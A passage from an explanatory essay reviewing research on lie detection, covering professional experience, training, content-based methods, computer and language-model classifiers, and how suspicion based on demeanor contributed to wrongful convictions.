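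A cue unrelated to lying would also produce a significant result in one study out of twenty. A reader who saw only the published studies would struggle to tell it from the weak but genuine cue. Luke reaches a similar conclusion about the research as a whole and advises caution about using the cues in practice.

The data from *Cues to Deception* show some of the pattern expected if he is right. In the part that Hartwig and Bond reproduce, the highest correlation is .45, for seeming indifferent, but it comes from only 100 people. The correlation for cooperativeness, −.32, comes from 222. Cues that researchers have studied in much larger numbers of people, such as eye contact, smiling and hand gestures, all have correlations at or near zero.

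Some evidence counts against Luke's argument. Hartwig and Bond's 2014 review included 33 unpublished reports among its 125, and lies were no harder to detect in those than in the published ones. If journals favored positive results, the two groups should have differed. This does not entirely answer Luke, since researchers can also inflate a correlation by measuring many behaviors and reporting only those that correlated with lying, whether or not they publish.

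The amount of detail is among the best supported of the stronger cues. Its correlation of −.20 comes from 24 samples with 883 people, so chance results in one or two studies could not easily account for it.

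## Whether experience, high stakes or training help

Most of the observers in these experiments were students judging strangers who had little reason to care whether anyone believed them. A detective or judge has years of practice, listens to people who may go to prison if they are disbelieved, and may have taken a course in spotting liars. Researchers have tested whether experience, high stakes or training makes observers more accurate.

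### Experience

In 19 of the studies that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, professionals and non-professionals judged the same statements. The non-professionals were slightly more accurate, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Even at the end of the margin of error most favorable to the professionals, their advantage would probably be less than one percentage point.

Across Bond and DePaulo's whole review, the 2,842 professionals were right 54.5 percent of the time and everyone else 53.3 percent. That gap almost disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences in study design. The professionals were also more suspicious, believing 52 percent of statements compared with 56 percent for the others. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who are often lied to at work lose the usual reluctance to call someone a liar. They add that students in these experiments usually judge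 fellow students, while professionals judge people unlike themselves, so some of the extra suspicion may come from social distance. Whatever its cause, the extra suspicion harms honest speakers without improving accuracy.

Another analysis pooled 108 studies with 16,537 participants to find out who is good at detecting lies. Age, education, sex and experience made no significant difference. The correlation between experience and accuracy was −.08, so more experienced observers did slightly worse, if anything.

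None of these figures describes judges alone. Bond and DePaulo's professionals included judges along with police officers, customs officials, psychiatrists, job interviewers, auditors and criminals, so the group's average is weak evidence about judges. But judges share the main obstacle to learning from experience, because they also seldom find out whether a witness they believed was lying.

People can also draw the wrong lessons from their own lies. *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve* describes two studies in which Vrij and his colleagues recorded participants lying and telling the truth, then asked them how they had behaved. The participants overestimated how much they had looked away and moved around while lying. They had in fact moved less when they lied. A police officer may therefore look for fidgeting because he wrongly remembers fidgeting when he lied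 himself.

Vrij believes that some professional groups are better than others at detecting lies. In a test Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan published in 1991, members of the US Secret Service were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for police officers and polygraph examiners and 53 percent for students. Bond and DePaulo attribute even scores of about 70 percent mainly to luck, since such scores turn up only in short tests. Someone who guesses about ten statements will get seven or more right about one time in six, so if sixty police officers took such a test and all of them guessed, about ten would score that well. Researchers would have to test the same people again with new speakers to find out whether their skill was real.

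Professionals don't seem to benefit from asking the questions in person any more than other people do. In an experiment with 30 police officers, half interrogated students playing guilty or innocent suspects, in whatever way they liked, and the other half watched the recordings. Neither group beat chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. With so few officers, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from asking the questions in person.

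### Confidence

Experience seems to make people more confident. Vrij reports that professionals are often surer than laypeople that they can tell truths from lies. This would help a court only if more confident people were right more often. Curci, Lanciano and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a correlation of .04 between confidence and accuracy. If that correlation applied to individual judgments, the more confident half of them would be right about 56 percent of the time and the less confident half about 52 percent.

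Curci and colleagues' own experiment may help to explain why. Fifty Italian volunteers each watched ten interviews from a set of twenty in which half the speakers were lying. The more confident observers were more accurate when the speaker was telling the truth and less accurate when the speaker was lying. One would expect this pattern if people feel sure when they believe someone and uneasy when they don't. Their confidence would then reflect how convincing the speaker was, and would mislead them when a liar was convincing.

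### Real suspects and high stakes

The strongest objection to laboratory research is that lying in a laboratory differs from lying in a police interview. Vrij, who has done much of this research, notes that student participants have little to gain or lose, are on average more intelligent than suspects, and lie about such things as their attitude to the death penalty.

Some experiments have varied the stakes by giving only some speakers a reason to want to be believed. In 20 studies of this kind, Bond and DePaulo found that lies were slightly easier to tell from truths when speakers were motivated. The difference disappeared when they compared all the studies with motivated speakers to all those without.

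They found that motivation had a clearer effect on how honest the speakers looked. Observers who watched silent video believed 54 percent of unmotivated speakers but only 47 percent of motivated ones. Motivation made no difference to how honest the speakers sounded. The fear of being disbelieved apparently makes people look like liars whether or not they are lying, which is a problem for innocent defendants, who have good reason to be afraid.

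A student trying to win a small prize still has far less at stake than a murder suspect. To study real suspects, researchers need recordings of police interviews, which are hard to get, and a way to know which statements were lies. In a 2002 study that Vrij describes, Samantha Mann, Vrij and Ray Bull obtained both for 16 suspects in cases of murder, rape, arson and other serious crimes. They chose passages where forensic evidence or reliable witnesses showed whether the suspect was lying.

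The researchers also matched each suspect's lies with truths on similar subjects. A suspect who truthfully gives his address and then lies about a killing may behave differently simply because the killing is more upsetting to talk about. One man, for example, truthfully described in detail how he had helped to kill someone, and later denied any involvement in the crime.

The suspects did not look away or fidget noticeably more when they lied. They paused more and blinked less, and the men moved their hands and arms less. Nervousness makes people blink more, while hard thinking makes them blink less, so Vrij concludes that mental effort affected the suspects more than fear did. He suggests that many of them were used to police interviews. The study had only 16 suspects, and Luke warns about small studies, so these particular signs may not appear in other groups. But the result counts against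 the idea that gaze aversion and fidgeting become good signs of lying once the stakes are high enough.

In *Detecting true lies*, Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) tested whether police officers could do better with such material. Ninety-nine officers from ordinary backgrounds watched clips from suspects' interviews, 54 in all, and were right 65 percent of the time, well above the usual 54 percent. If they were equally accurate on truths and lies, a judgment of "lie" had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which would raise a 10 percent probability that a suspect was lying to 17 percent.

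The officers who mentioned signs to do with the suspect's story tended to be more accurate, and those who mentioned gaze aversion and fidgeting tended to be less accurate. Vrij adds that the more an officer agreed with the signs taught in police manuals, the less accurate the officer was. Some of the improvement over laboratory results may therefore have come from what the suspects said, which a transcript preserves.

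Officers who considered themselves experienced at interviewing suspects also did better, which is the best evidence that experience helps. This conflicts with the pooled analysis, though the two used somewhat different measures of experience. An officer who spends years directing traffic may learn nothing about lying suspects. Police forces may also give more interviews to officers who were already good at them. As in the laboratory, confident officers were not significantly more accurate.

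Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft (2014), in *High stakes lies*, report even higher scores, 72 percent for police and 68 percent for other people. More confident observers did tend to be more accurate. These results are hard to reconcile with Brennen and Magnussen (2020), who write in *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* that observers do no better in field studies than in laboratory studies. Their examples include studies of relatives who pleaded on television for help in solving a murder, some of whom turned out to be the killers. Observers were close to chance in most of these studies. The one exception Brennen and Magnussen mention is also by Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft.

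Differences between speakers could account for much of this disagreement. Researchers who study real crimes have few recordings to choose from, and a few obvious liars can raise everyone's score. The narrow gap between police and others in the 2014 study also suggests that the high scores had more to do with the material than with police skill. Scores of 65 and 72 percent should not be dismissed as chance, but they come from small collections of unusual cases. Even if an observer is right about 72 percent of liars and 72 percent of truth-tellers, their judgment that someone is lying would raise a 10 percent suspicion only to 22 percent.

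### Whether groups do better

Jurors who watch the same witness may all misjudge him in the same way. But in at least one study, by Wright Whelan and colleagues, the observers' consensus was right in 92 percent of cases, far above the average for individuals.

A result like this is possible if only a few speakers mislead most observers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 75 percent of observers correctly judge each ordinary speaker, but only 20 percent correctly judge each misleading speaker, and that 8 percent of speakers are misleading. The average observer will then be right about 71 percent of the time. A majority vote of a large group will be right about 92 percent of the time, because it corrects scattered errors about the ordinary speakers and fails only on the misleading ones.

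In the usual experiment, where individuals score 54 percent, the majority probably misjudges many more speakers, so a vote would help much less. Deliberation also differs from a vote because jurors who talk to one another may notice a contradiction that some of them missed. They may also defer to whoever sounds most certain, and certainty is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Training

Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) found little reason to think investigators can tell true confessions from false ones. They described the gains from training programs as "small and unreliable." The results of a later meta-analysis of 30 studies with 3,614 participants, mostly students, were slightly more encouraging. On average, training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations.

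Participants in these studies judged only about 20 statements each, so luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An improvement of 0.33 standard deviations is therefore roughly 4 points, enough to raise someone's accuracy from 54 percent to 58.

The result depended heavily on what the course taught.

| What participants learned or received | Average improvement (standard deviations) | Rough equivalent (percentage points) |
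|---|---|---|
| Features of what people say | 0.65 | 7 |
| Visible behavior, voice or both | 0.28 | 3 |
| Only whether each judgment was right | 0.19 | 2 |

In a separate breakdown, courses that dealt only with the voice had almost no effect (0.03). This is to be expected, since what people say is a somewhat better guide to whether they are lying than how they look or sound. A course that raised accuracy from 54 to 61 percent would still leave people wrong about nearly four statements in ten.

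Participants in the laboratory improved very little even though they found out at once whether they were right. Being told that a judgment was wrong does not show a person which sign misled them. Officials often say that they learned to judge honesty on the job, where they rarely get such immediate feedback.

Most courses taught people to look for signs of lying. In the studies that reported truths and lies separately, these courses made participants better at recognizing lies (0.55) but not truths (−0.05). Courses that taught the signs of a true account made participants much better at recognizing truths (0.78) and somewhat better at recognizing lies (0.25). Only four studies of courses on signs of truth reported separate figures, and all four taught participants to judge the content of the account, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to looking for truth and how much to attending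 to content. Knowing this would be useful to an asylum office worried about rejecting honest applicants.

Training may help less in practice. Published studies reported nearly twice the improvement of unpublished ones (0.37 compared with 0.20). On average, courses that consisted only of a lecture or video had no effect, and neither did courses of 20 minutes or less. Results from three studies that taught a mixture of behavior, voice and content ranged from a large improvement to a marked decline. The training studies also provide little evidence on whether an officer would remember the lesson a year later, when faced with someone very different from the speakers in the course.

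### Microexpressions

Some popular courses teach people to spot microexpressions, facial expressions that last less than a second. The idea comes mainly from Ekman, who held that emotions produce much the same facial expressions everywhere, and that an emotion someone is trying to hide may show briefly before the person can suppress it. On this view, a trained observer would notice fear or contempt that everyone else misses.

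Even if such flashes occur, they could show only that someone is hiding an emotion. An honest witness may hide her anger at an insulting question or her fear of the man she is accusing. The observer would still have to work out why she felt that way, the same problem that leads to the Othello error.

Brennen and Magnussen say the theory has no scientific support as a method of detecting lies. They cite a 2019 experiment by Jordan and colleagues, who compared people trained with a microexpression program, people given a sham course and people given no training. The test included videos of real liars with a great deal to lose, which should have suited the program. All three groups scored below chance. Since the untrained participants also did badly, the course may not have caused the trained group's errors. The speakers' demeanor was probably misleading, like that of the mismatched speakers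 in Levine's experiments, and the training did not prevent people from being misled.

Such courses still have customers in the legal professions. According to Brennen and Magnussen, a professional organization in Norway advertised one called "Spot a liar" to lawyers in 2018. An American law professor was to teach "scientifically proven methods" for seeing concealed emotions and detecting lies "even over the phone."

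### Watching passengers at airports

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas on a large scale is an American airport program called SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), which aimed to identify possible terrorists from their behavior. This is harder than judging a witness, because most passengers have made no statement to assess, so officers have to infer their intentions from cues such as how they stand in line.

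Brennen and Magnussen write that programs of this kind have failed scientific tests. They also describe two studies from similar settings. In one, during routine police checks of cars in which some occupants had a minor crime to conceal, observers detected the real offenders no better than chance. In the other, a fairly realistic study of "smugglers" at a border crossing, observers who attended to signs of nervousness did worse than chance. Travelers have many reasons to be nervous, such as a missed connection or a fear of flying, and a smuggler who expects officers to look for nervousness can prepare for that.

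The main difficulty is that attackers are so rare that even very accurate officers would stop mostly harmless travelers. Suppose that 10 of every 10 million passengers plan an attack, and that officers stop 90 percent of the attackers and 1 percent of everyone else. They would stop 9 attackers and about 100,000 harmless travelers, or one attacker for every 11,000 people stopped. If they made errors at the same rates as the typical laboratory observer, they would miss about half of the attackers and stop 3.9 million harmless travelers.

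A supporter of the program could fairly answer that officers also look for smugglers and other offenders, who are much more common than terrorists, and that stopping someone for a few questions is not a conviction. Counting these other offenders makes the arithmetic less extreme, but officers would still need to be better than chance at picking them out. How much a stop matters depends on what happens next. If the officer who made the stop also interprets the traveler's answers, his first impression may bias his interpretation.

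### Why real trials are so hard to study

The best test of all this would be to record real witnesses testifying in court, ask judges or jurors whom they believed, and check their answers against the truth. The last step is usually impossible, and the verdict can't be used in place of the truth. If jurors convicted every defendant who looked shifty, demeanor would appear to predict guilt perfectly, even if the two were unrelated. Confessions don't depend on what the jury thought, but some are false, and police may have pressed hardest on the suspects who looked guilty.

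Mann, Vrij and Bull avoided these problems by relying on forensic evidence and reliable witnesses, which limited them to cases where such evidence existed. When the evidence clearly shows that a suspect lied, a court has little need to judge his demeanor. Courts rely on demeanor most when there is no such evidence, and in those cases researchers can't check the answer either. People may also lie differently when they know that nothing can contradict them. Whether accuracy is high or low in cases that the evidence has settled, it wouldn't prove that accuracy is similar in the others.

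DNA testing has exposed some wrongful convictions years later, and Brennen and Magnussen note that lying witnesses contributed to convictions of innocent people in the United States. Such cases show that fact-finders sometimes believe liars. An error rate can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody knows how many other convictions rested on lies that no test could expose, or how often jurors disbelieved honest witnesses.

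A judge's accuracy is also harder to measure on testimony than on a short clip. A witness who speaks for a day may be truthful about the argument, mistaken about the time and lying about who threw the first punch. Researchers would need to know whether each statement was true and what the witness believed when making it. If they staged a crime and held real cross-examinations, they could know which statements were true and some of what the witnesses believed. But they could not ethically threaten the witnesses with prison, so the study would not show whether people behave differently when their liberty depends on being believed.

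## Checking content and evidence instead of behavior

Detectives can compare a suspect's story with witness accounts, documents and how such events usually happen, even when they can't tell from the suspect's face whether he is lying. Researchers have developed several procedures for doing this. Most are more accurate than watching the speaker, but they depend on what evidence is available in the case.

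### Comparing a statement with known facts

Suppose a student gets nearly full marks on a trivia quiz and denies having cheated. Watching the denial gives an observer little evidence of whether it is true. But an observer who also knows that hardly anyone could answer those questions has good reason to doubt it, however calm the student looks.

J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw tested the value of such background knowledge in ten studies published in 2010. People with useful information about the situation judged significantly better than chance whether speakers were lying. Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), an article from a company that trains interrogators, reports the result as good news for investigators. But according to the passage it quotes, the researchers varied only the background information in all but one of the studies.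 The speakers' demeanor stayed the same in those studies, so it can't explain the improvement.

*Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014) gives more weight to what people say, understood in context, than to their nonverbal behavior. This method fails when the observer's background knowledge is wrong. An observer who mistakenly thinks a quiz was hard will accuse students who simply knew the answers of cheating. The method also can't expose a liar whose story fits everything the observer knows.

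### Holding back the evidence

The psychologist Maria Hartwig and her colleagues developed an interviewing method called the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer first lists the innocent explanations for a piece of evidence. She then asks the suspect for a full account without mentioning the evidence, and asks questions that would bring out each innocent explanation if it were true. She reveals the evidence only after the suspect has answered.

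In an invented case, someone steals cash from a garden center's office on a Saturday afternoon. The police have a receipt showing that a former employee's bank card paid for a coffee there at 3:10. If the detective starts by showing him the receipt, he can say that he stopped for a coffee and went home, whether or not he is the thief.

Suppose she instead asks him to describe his Saturday, then whether he went near the garden center and whether anyone else uses his card. An innocent man will probably mention the coffee. A thief who doesn't know about the receipt may say he was at home all day and nobody else has the card. When she shows him the receipt, he has to change his story or explain why he hid the visit.

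The receipt still doesn't prove that he stole anything. An innocent man may forget a coffee, or hide the visit because he was meeting a lover. The method's value depends on how often innocent people leave such things out. If 60 percent of thieves and 10 percent of innocent suspects deny the visit, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability of guilt from 10 percent to 40 percent. If 20 percent of innocent suspects deny it, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises only to 25 percent.

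*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) lists this technique among several that can bring people's accuracy to about 70 percent. Accuracy may be lower in police work, because researchers who stage a crime can make sure that useful, genuine evidence exists and that the guilty person doesn't know about it. A detective may have no such evidence, or the suspect may guess what the detective has and admit the visit at once.

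Someone who only watches the interview may gain nothing from it. If nobody tells him about the receipt, the thief's claim to have been at home sounds like any other alibi. The technique produces a contradiction, but it doesn't make a liar's face or voice easier to read. An observer can recognize the contradiction only if he knows the evidence, and then he could find it just as well in a transcript.

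### Detail and content analysis

When there is no receipt to check, a fact-finder can still examine the account itself. In a 2023 study, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues tested a very simple rule: judge how detailed a statement is and ignore everything else. Loconte and colleagues also list this rule among the methods that reach about 70 percent accuracy.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the older research. The correlation between detail and lying in *Cues to Deception* implies that someone who relies on detail alone would be right at most about 58 percent of the time. The truths and lies in the newer experiments may have differed more in detail than those in the older ones. If so, the rule will work less well where the difference is smaller. Anyone using the rule also needs to know how much detail to expect from the speaker. Even a long account of a car accident may have less detail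 than the driver could be expected to give, but more than a passenger who was asleep in the back could.

German courts accept a more elaborate analysis from expert psychologists, mostly in cases of alleged sexual abuse with little evidence besides the complainant's account. The expert interviews the complainant and applies criteria-based content analysis, which examines the statement for features that should be more common in memories than in inventions, such as unexpected complications, reported conversation and admitted gaps in memory.

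The expert also considers whether this person could have made up an account of that quality, and whether someone could have suggested it to them. The expert starts by assuming that the account does not come from real experience, and abandons that assumption only if it can't explain what the witness said. This protects the accused, but an honest witness who remembers little may fail the test. An account with little detail doesn't show that the witness is lying, and the court still decides whom to believe.

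A related method, reality monitoring, looks for mentions of sights, sounds, places and times, on the theory that real memories contain more of them. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses that put the accuracy of both methods at about 70 percent. It gives a lower figure, 59.7 percent, for counting only details that someone could check, such as a named companion or a card payment.

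They also criticize how researchers arrived at such figures. Many studies of the manual methods were small and measured accuracy on the same statements used to set the scoring rule, which makes a method look more accurate than it will be on new statements. The same problem affects the formulas that combine many cues.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) cites research suggesting that people who speak a second language may give simpler, less detailed accounts that look like lies even when they are true. Liars can also add convincing detail by borrowing from real life. A man who describes a real fishing trip but says it happened on the day of a murder can supply the weather, the conversation and the broken reel from memory.

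### Scoring statements by computer

A computer can count such features in thousands of statements. Researchers label statements as true or false, convert the text to numbers and train a program to predict the labels. The 2026 review by Loconte and colleagues covers 25 years of this work, with 289 reports and 6,136 programs. They combined the results of 3,653 programs and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 percent on an even mix of truths and lies.

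The next table applies the review's figures to someone the police consider 10 percent likely to be lying. It assumes that each method misjudges truths and lies at the same rate.

| Method | Average accuracy | Probability of lying after a "lie" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Counting single features with word lists | 55.2% | 12% |
| Counting details that could be checked | 59.7% | 14% |
| Criteria-based content analysis or reality monitoring | 70% | 21% |
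| Making the interview mentally harder for the speaker | 71% | 21% |
| Trained computer programs | 74.4% | 24% |

Quite different methods reach between 70 and 75 percent accuracy, so Loconte and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how well anyone can detect lies from words. Newer technology has barely improved accuracy. Programs that represented a text's meaning as a long list of numbers were only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than programs that used simpler features such as word counts. Large language models (AI systems trained on text to generate text) did slightly worse than older statistical methods. However, the comparison included only twelve reports that used these models, and the search for studies ended in March 2025.

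Researchers often didn't know which statements were lies, so it is uncertain whether 74.4 percent is a ceiling or only an average of unreliable results. Only 36 of the 289 reports used material that researchers could fully check, such as descriptions of an object. In another 75, the researchers inferred who was lying, sometimes from a court's decision or a rater's impression. A program trained on court decisions learns to predict whom the court believed, and will look accurate even when it copies the court's mistakes.

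The most popular collection of texts, a set of hotel reviews used in 74 reports, has a different flaw. The genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, while paid online workers wrote the fake ones. A program can therefore score well by distinguishing travelers from paid workers, which won't help it detect a traveler who lies.

Researchers tested only 24 percent of the programs on a different set of statements, which is one way to find out whether a program has learned something more general. On these tests, accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average, and in some studies it fell to chance when the topic changed. The programs also made poor use of base rates. When nine statements in ten were of the same kind, their expected accuracy was 83.6 percent, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 90 percent of the time.

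### Separating lies from false statements

In most of these experiments, a lie is also a false statement, so a program might succeed by noticing that a statement is implausible or untrue. Velutharambath and colleagues designed a study to prevent this. They asked people in German and English to argue for a given claim, such as that camels store water in their humps, and to report what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer did not believe the claim, whether or not it was true. In the later versions, writers reported their beliefs before and after writing, in case writing the argument had changed their minds.

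None of the language features researchers usually associate with lying had a statistically significant correlation with deception in these texts. The programs did little better than guessing, including some that did well on other collections. The best of these scored close to 0.8 on a set of arguments about moral issues, where guessing scores about 0.5. On the new texts, the language models scored at most 0.57, apart from one higher score that came mainly from calling everything a lie.

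The language models had instructions to give more weight to the writer's intention than to the facts, but the reasons they gave were often about the facts. One writer argued that camels store water in their humps, which he didn't believe, and called the correct explanation, that the humps contain fat, a common misconception. A model judged him honest on the grounds that he was correcting a misconception. The models also called some sincere writers deceptive for getting the science wrong, so a court that used such a program could mistake an honest error for a lie.

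The study is less damaging to content analysis than its title suggests. The essay writers had nothing at stake and argued about general facts, as in a debating exercise. Content analysis relies on signs of personal memory, which are unlikely to appear in an essay on a topic such as camels. The study does show that a high score on one collection of lies is a poor predictor of the score on another.

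### Asking a language model who is lying

Anyone can now ask a chatbot whether someone is lying. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was told to play various characters and judge whether people in recordings were lying. Its highest accuracy was 57.7 percent, for people talking about their friends, and it rated most of those speakers as honest. In interviews about cheating, it rated more than three quarters of the people as liars.

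*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an article from Markowitz's university, reports that in one of the experiments the model caught 85.8 percent of the lies but recognized only 19.5 percent of the truths, so it called 80.5 percent of the honest speakers liars. Its accusations therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.07, which made them almost worthless as evidence. A model that calls most speakers liars does especially badly when most of them are honest. With a realistic share of liars, its accuracy fell to 15.9 percent on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70 percent of the time.

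That model is now old. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave 700 written statements to four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and collected 39,200 judgments. The models were right 54.6 percent of the time, almost exactly the human average.

The researchers also told the models to apply one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the trials supplied relevant passages from the theory's main publications. The passages made no difference to accuracy. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9 to 58.8 percent across the theories, and was highest with the theory that honest accounts contain more details and complications. But the choice of theory had a large effect on how often the models judged statements honest. They did so for 88 percent of statements under Levine's truth-default theory and 32 percent under a theory that liars avoid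 details someone could check. Telling a model what to look for thus mainly changed which mistakes it made, much as suspicion does in people.

Markowitz and Levine cite a better result from a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues, in which language models correctly judged nearly 80 percent of statements from real trials. However, those statements were labeled truthful or deceptive partly on the basis of the verdicts. The same models did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends.

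### How people use a machine's accusation

Lawyers who accept some role for such programs usually want a human to make the final decision. This helps only if people can tell when the program is wrong. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, a program was right 69 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its judgments.

In their own 2025 experiment, Loconte and colleagues had 373 people each read ten statements about accidents, operations and missed deadlines. Each statement came with a rating from an invented AI. The researchers made the AI right either 54 or 89 percent of the time and told participants which. They measured performance as the chance that a randomly chosen truth receives a more trusting rating than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing scores 0.5. The more accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its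 ratings scored 0.76. People who saw the less accurate AI's ratings did no better than that AI, within the margin of error.

Participants resisted accusations most. On a 100-point scale, they moved an average of 19 points toward "truthful" when the AI labeled a statement a lie, but only 5 points the other way when it labeled one true. They also moved further from the AI's rating when the AI was more confident. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as a rejection of confident accusations, but part of it would occur even if people ignored the AI, because someone who rates every statement as probably true will be closer to a hesitant "lie" rating than to a confident one. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, adds that participants were not rewarded for being right, so some may not have thought hard about when to trust the AI.

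von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, did pay for accuracy, and used a real program. It was right about 67 percent of 1,536 statements about weekend plans. Each of 2,040 people then judged one statement. Those without the program accused only 19 percent of the writers, although they knew that half of the statements were lies. When everyone saw the program's verdict, people followed 40 percent of its accusations. When they had to pay five pence to see the verdict, about a third did so, and these people followed 85 percent of its accusations.

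People who bought the verdict may have followed it because they already trusted the program, not because they had paid, while the others would have ignored it even if they had seen it. Von Schenk and colleagues show that this would explain the numbers. If 30 percent of people would choose to see the verdict and accuse about 60 percent of writers, and the rest accuse 20 percent as usual, the overall rate is 32 percent, close to the 30 percent they observed when everyone saw it. The buyers do not seem to have been especially suspicious to begin with. People who asked for a verdict and didn't get one made only slightly more accusations than people who didn't ask, and that difference could be due to chance.

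If police officers behave the same way, those who choose to consult such a program will usually act on it when it flags a statement as a lie. This program flagged 81 percent of lies but also 47 percent of true statements, so if an officer thought there was a 10 percent chance that a statement was a lie, a flag would raise that chance only to 16 percent.

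## Reading guilt into grief during an investigation

Police often form an opinion of someone before they have a statement to check. At a house where someone has died, they may compare the survivors' behavior with how they think grieving people should behave. They are judging whether an emotion is appropriate, not whether a statement is true. Leonetti (2023), in *The Myth of the Appropriate Response to Trauma*, identifies three assumptions behind such judgments: that there is a normal way to react to tragedy, that people who react differently do so because they are guilty, and that police, witnesses and jurors can tell real grief from a performance.

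### From first suspicion to closing argument

In 1989, someone raped and murdered a high-school student in Peekskill, New York. Police suspected her classmate Jeffrey Deskovic because he seemed "overly distraught," as Bean, Wulff and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Caller to Suspect*. Deskovic, who was 16, confessed after hours of questioning. DNA tests before the trial showed that semen from the victim's body was not his, but the jury convicted him. In 2006 the DNA led to another man, who admitted the murder, and a court exonerated Deskovic after he had spent nearly 16 years in prison.

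Marty Tankleff, another exonerated man, falsely confessed to killing his parents after a detective thought he was "too calm." An officer who suspects both the calmest fifth and the most distressed fifth of innocent people will suspect 40 percent of them.

A bad impression can determine how police question someone. Under the Reid method, which many American police agencies use, an investigator first decides whether a suspect is probably guilty, partly from body language. If he thinks so, he moves on to a more coercive interrogation designed to produce a confession. An innocent person who makes a bad impression therefore faces methods meant for the guilty. If he confesses, the confession seems to confirm the impression that led to it, and detectives have less reason to look for anyone else. A jury convicted Deskovic after he confessed, even though a DNA test had excluded him.

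The same gesture can look innocent or sinister depending on what the observer suspects. After the British student Meredith Kercher was murdered in Perugia, Italy, in 2007, police saw her American roommate, Amanda Knox, embracing her boyfriend near the scene. Both sides agree that he was stroking her, but the police thought this was inappropriately sexual, while Knox says he was comforting her.

Leonetti writes that the police had no physical evidence against Knox when they concluded from her behavior that she was involved, though she had also given inconsistent accounts of where she had been. Prosecutors later also relied on disputed DNA traces. Italian courts convicted her, acquitted her, convicted her again and finally acquitted her in 2015. Leonetti treats the case as contested because people still disagree about whether the convictions or the acquittals were wrong.

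Witnesses may also change their accounts once they know whom the police suspect. Cameron Todd Willingham's three daughters died in a fire at their home in Texas in 1991. According to Leonetti, he first became a suspect because of his behavior, and one neighbor told investigators that his grief during the fire had seemed "hysterical." A police chaplain at first described Willingham as so frantic that others had to restrain him. After investigators decided the fire was arson, the chaplain said he'd had the feeling that Willingham was in complete control.

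At trial, prosecutors relied mainly on burn patterns and also called a jailhouse informant, who said Willingham had confessed to him. Most fire scientists have since rejected that way of reading burn patterns, and the informant later took back his testimony. Texas executed Willingham in 2004 and has never exonerated him. If the fire was an accident, his demeanor could not have been evidence of arson.

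Even experts examining a physical trace can be swayed by what they know about a case. The neuroscientist Itiel Dror and his colleagues gave fingerprint examiners prints they had judged in past cases, without telling them so. Some examiners reversed their earlier conclusions when given misleading information, such as that a suspect had been in custody at the time of the crime. Unlike a fingerprint, a neighbor's memory of a man's face may also change over time.

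American evidence rules make it easy to tell a jury about such impressions. A neighbor or detective may say that the defendant seemed evasive, theatrical or indifferent, because the rules let ordinary witnesses give rational opinions based on what they saw. A psychologist who wanted to testify that the defendant's reaction suggested guilt would have to show that a reliable method supported that opinion. Prosecutors can argue that the reaction suggests guilt or leave jurors to infer it, although courts limit what prosecutors may say about a defendant's behavior in the courtroom.

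In New Zealand, David Bain said he had come home one morning in 1994 to find his parents and three siblings dead. In his closing address, the prosecutor called Bain's behavior "unusual," "disturbed," "obsessional" and "bizarre." The prosecution also had physical evidence, including Bain's fingerprints on the rifle. The defense argued that Bain's father had shot the others and then himself. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from New Zealand, quashed Bain's murder convictions in 2007, and a new jury acquitted him in 2009. The acquittal means the prosecution failed to prove his guilt. Unlike the DNA match in Deskovic's case, it does not establish who the killer was.

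Telling jurors that people react differently to trauma may not be enough to stop them from treating a flat manner as a sign of guilt. In an experiment by Amy Bradfield Douglass and colleagues, participants learned that both flat and emotional reactions are normal, then watched a recorded interrogation. They still thought the suspect was much more likely to be guilty when his or her manner was flat.

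### How people react and what others expect

People in acute distress may scream, go numb, speak in a controlled voice or seem detached. The psychologists Camille Wortman and Roxane Cohen Silver argued in 1989 that people wrongly assume distress is inevitable after a loss, and so treat its absence as a sign that something is wrong with the mourner. A detective who takes a lack of tears as a sign of guilt makes a similar mistake.

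Like any other cue, a flat reaction is evidence of guilt only if it is more common among the guilty. Suppose that 30 percent of killers and 20 percent of innocent relatives seem flat. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a 10 percent probability of guilt to about 14 percent. Leonetti points out that nobody has reliable figures for this comparison.

People who expect victims to be very emotional tend to find calmer victims less credible, which psychologists call the "emotional victim effect." But too much emotion can also count against a witness. In a study of reactions to a child's testimony about sexual abuse, Jonathan Golding and colleagues found that people were less likely to believe a child who was either completely calm or hysterical than one who was teary.

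How much emotion people expect also depends on who is speaking and about what. Observers expect more emotion from women than from men, and more from a defendant accused of killing a spouse than from one accused of killing a stranger. Two people who react in the same way may therefore make very different impressions.

### When autism looks like indifference

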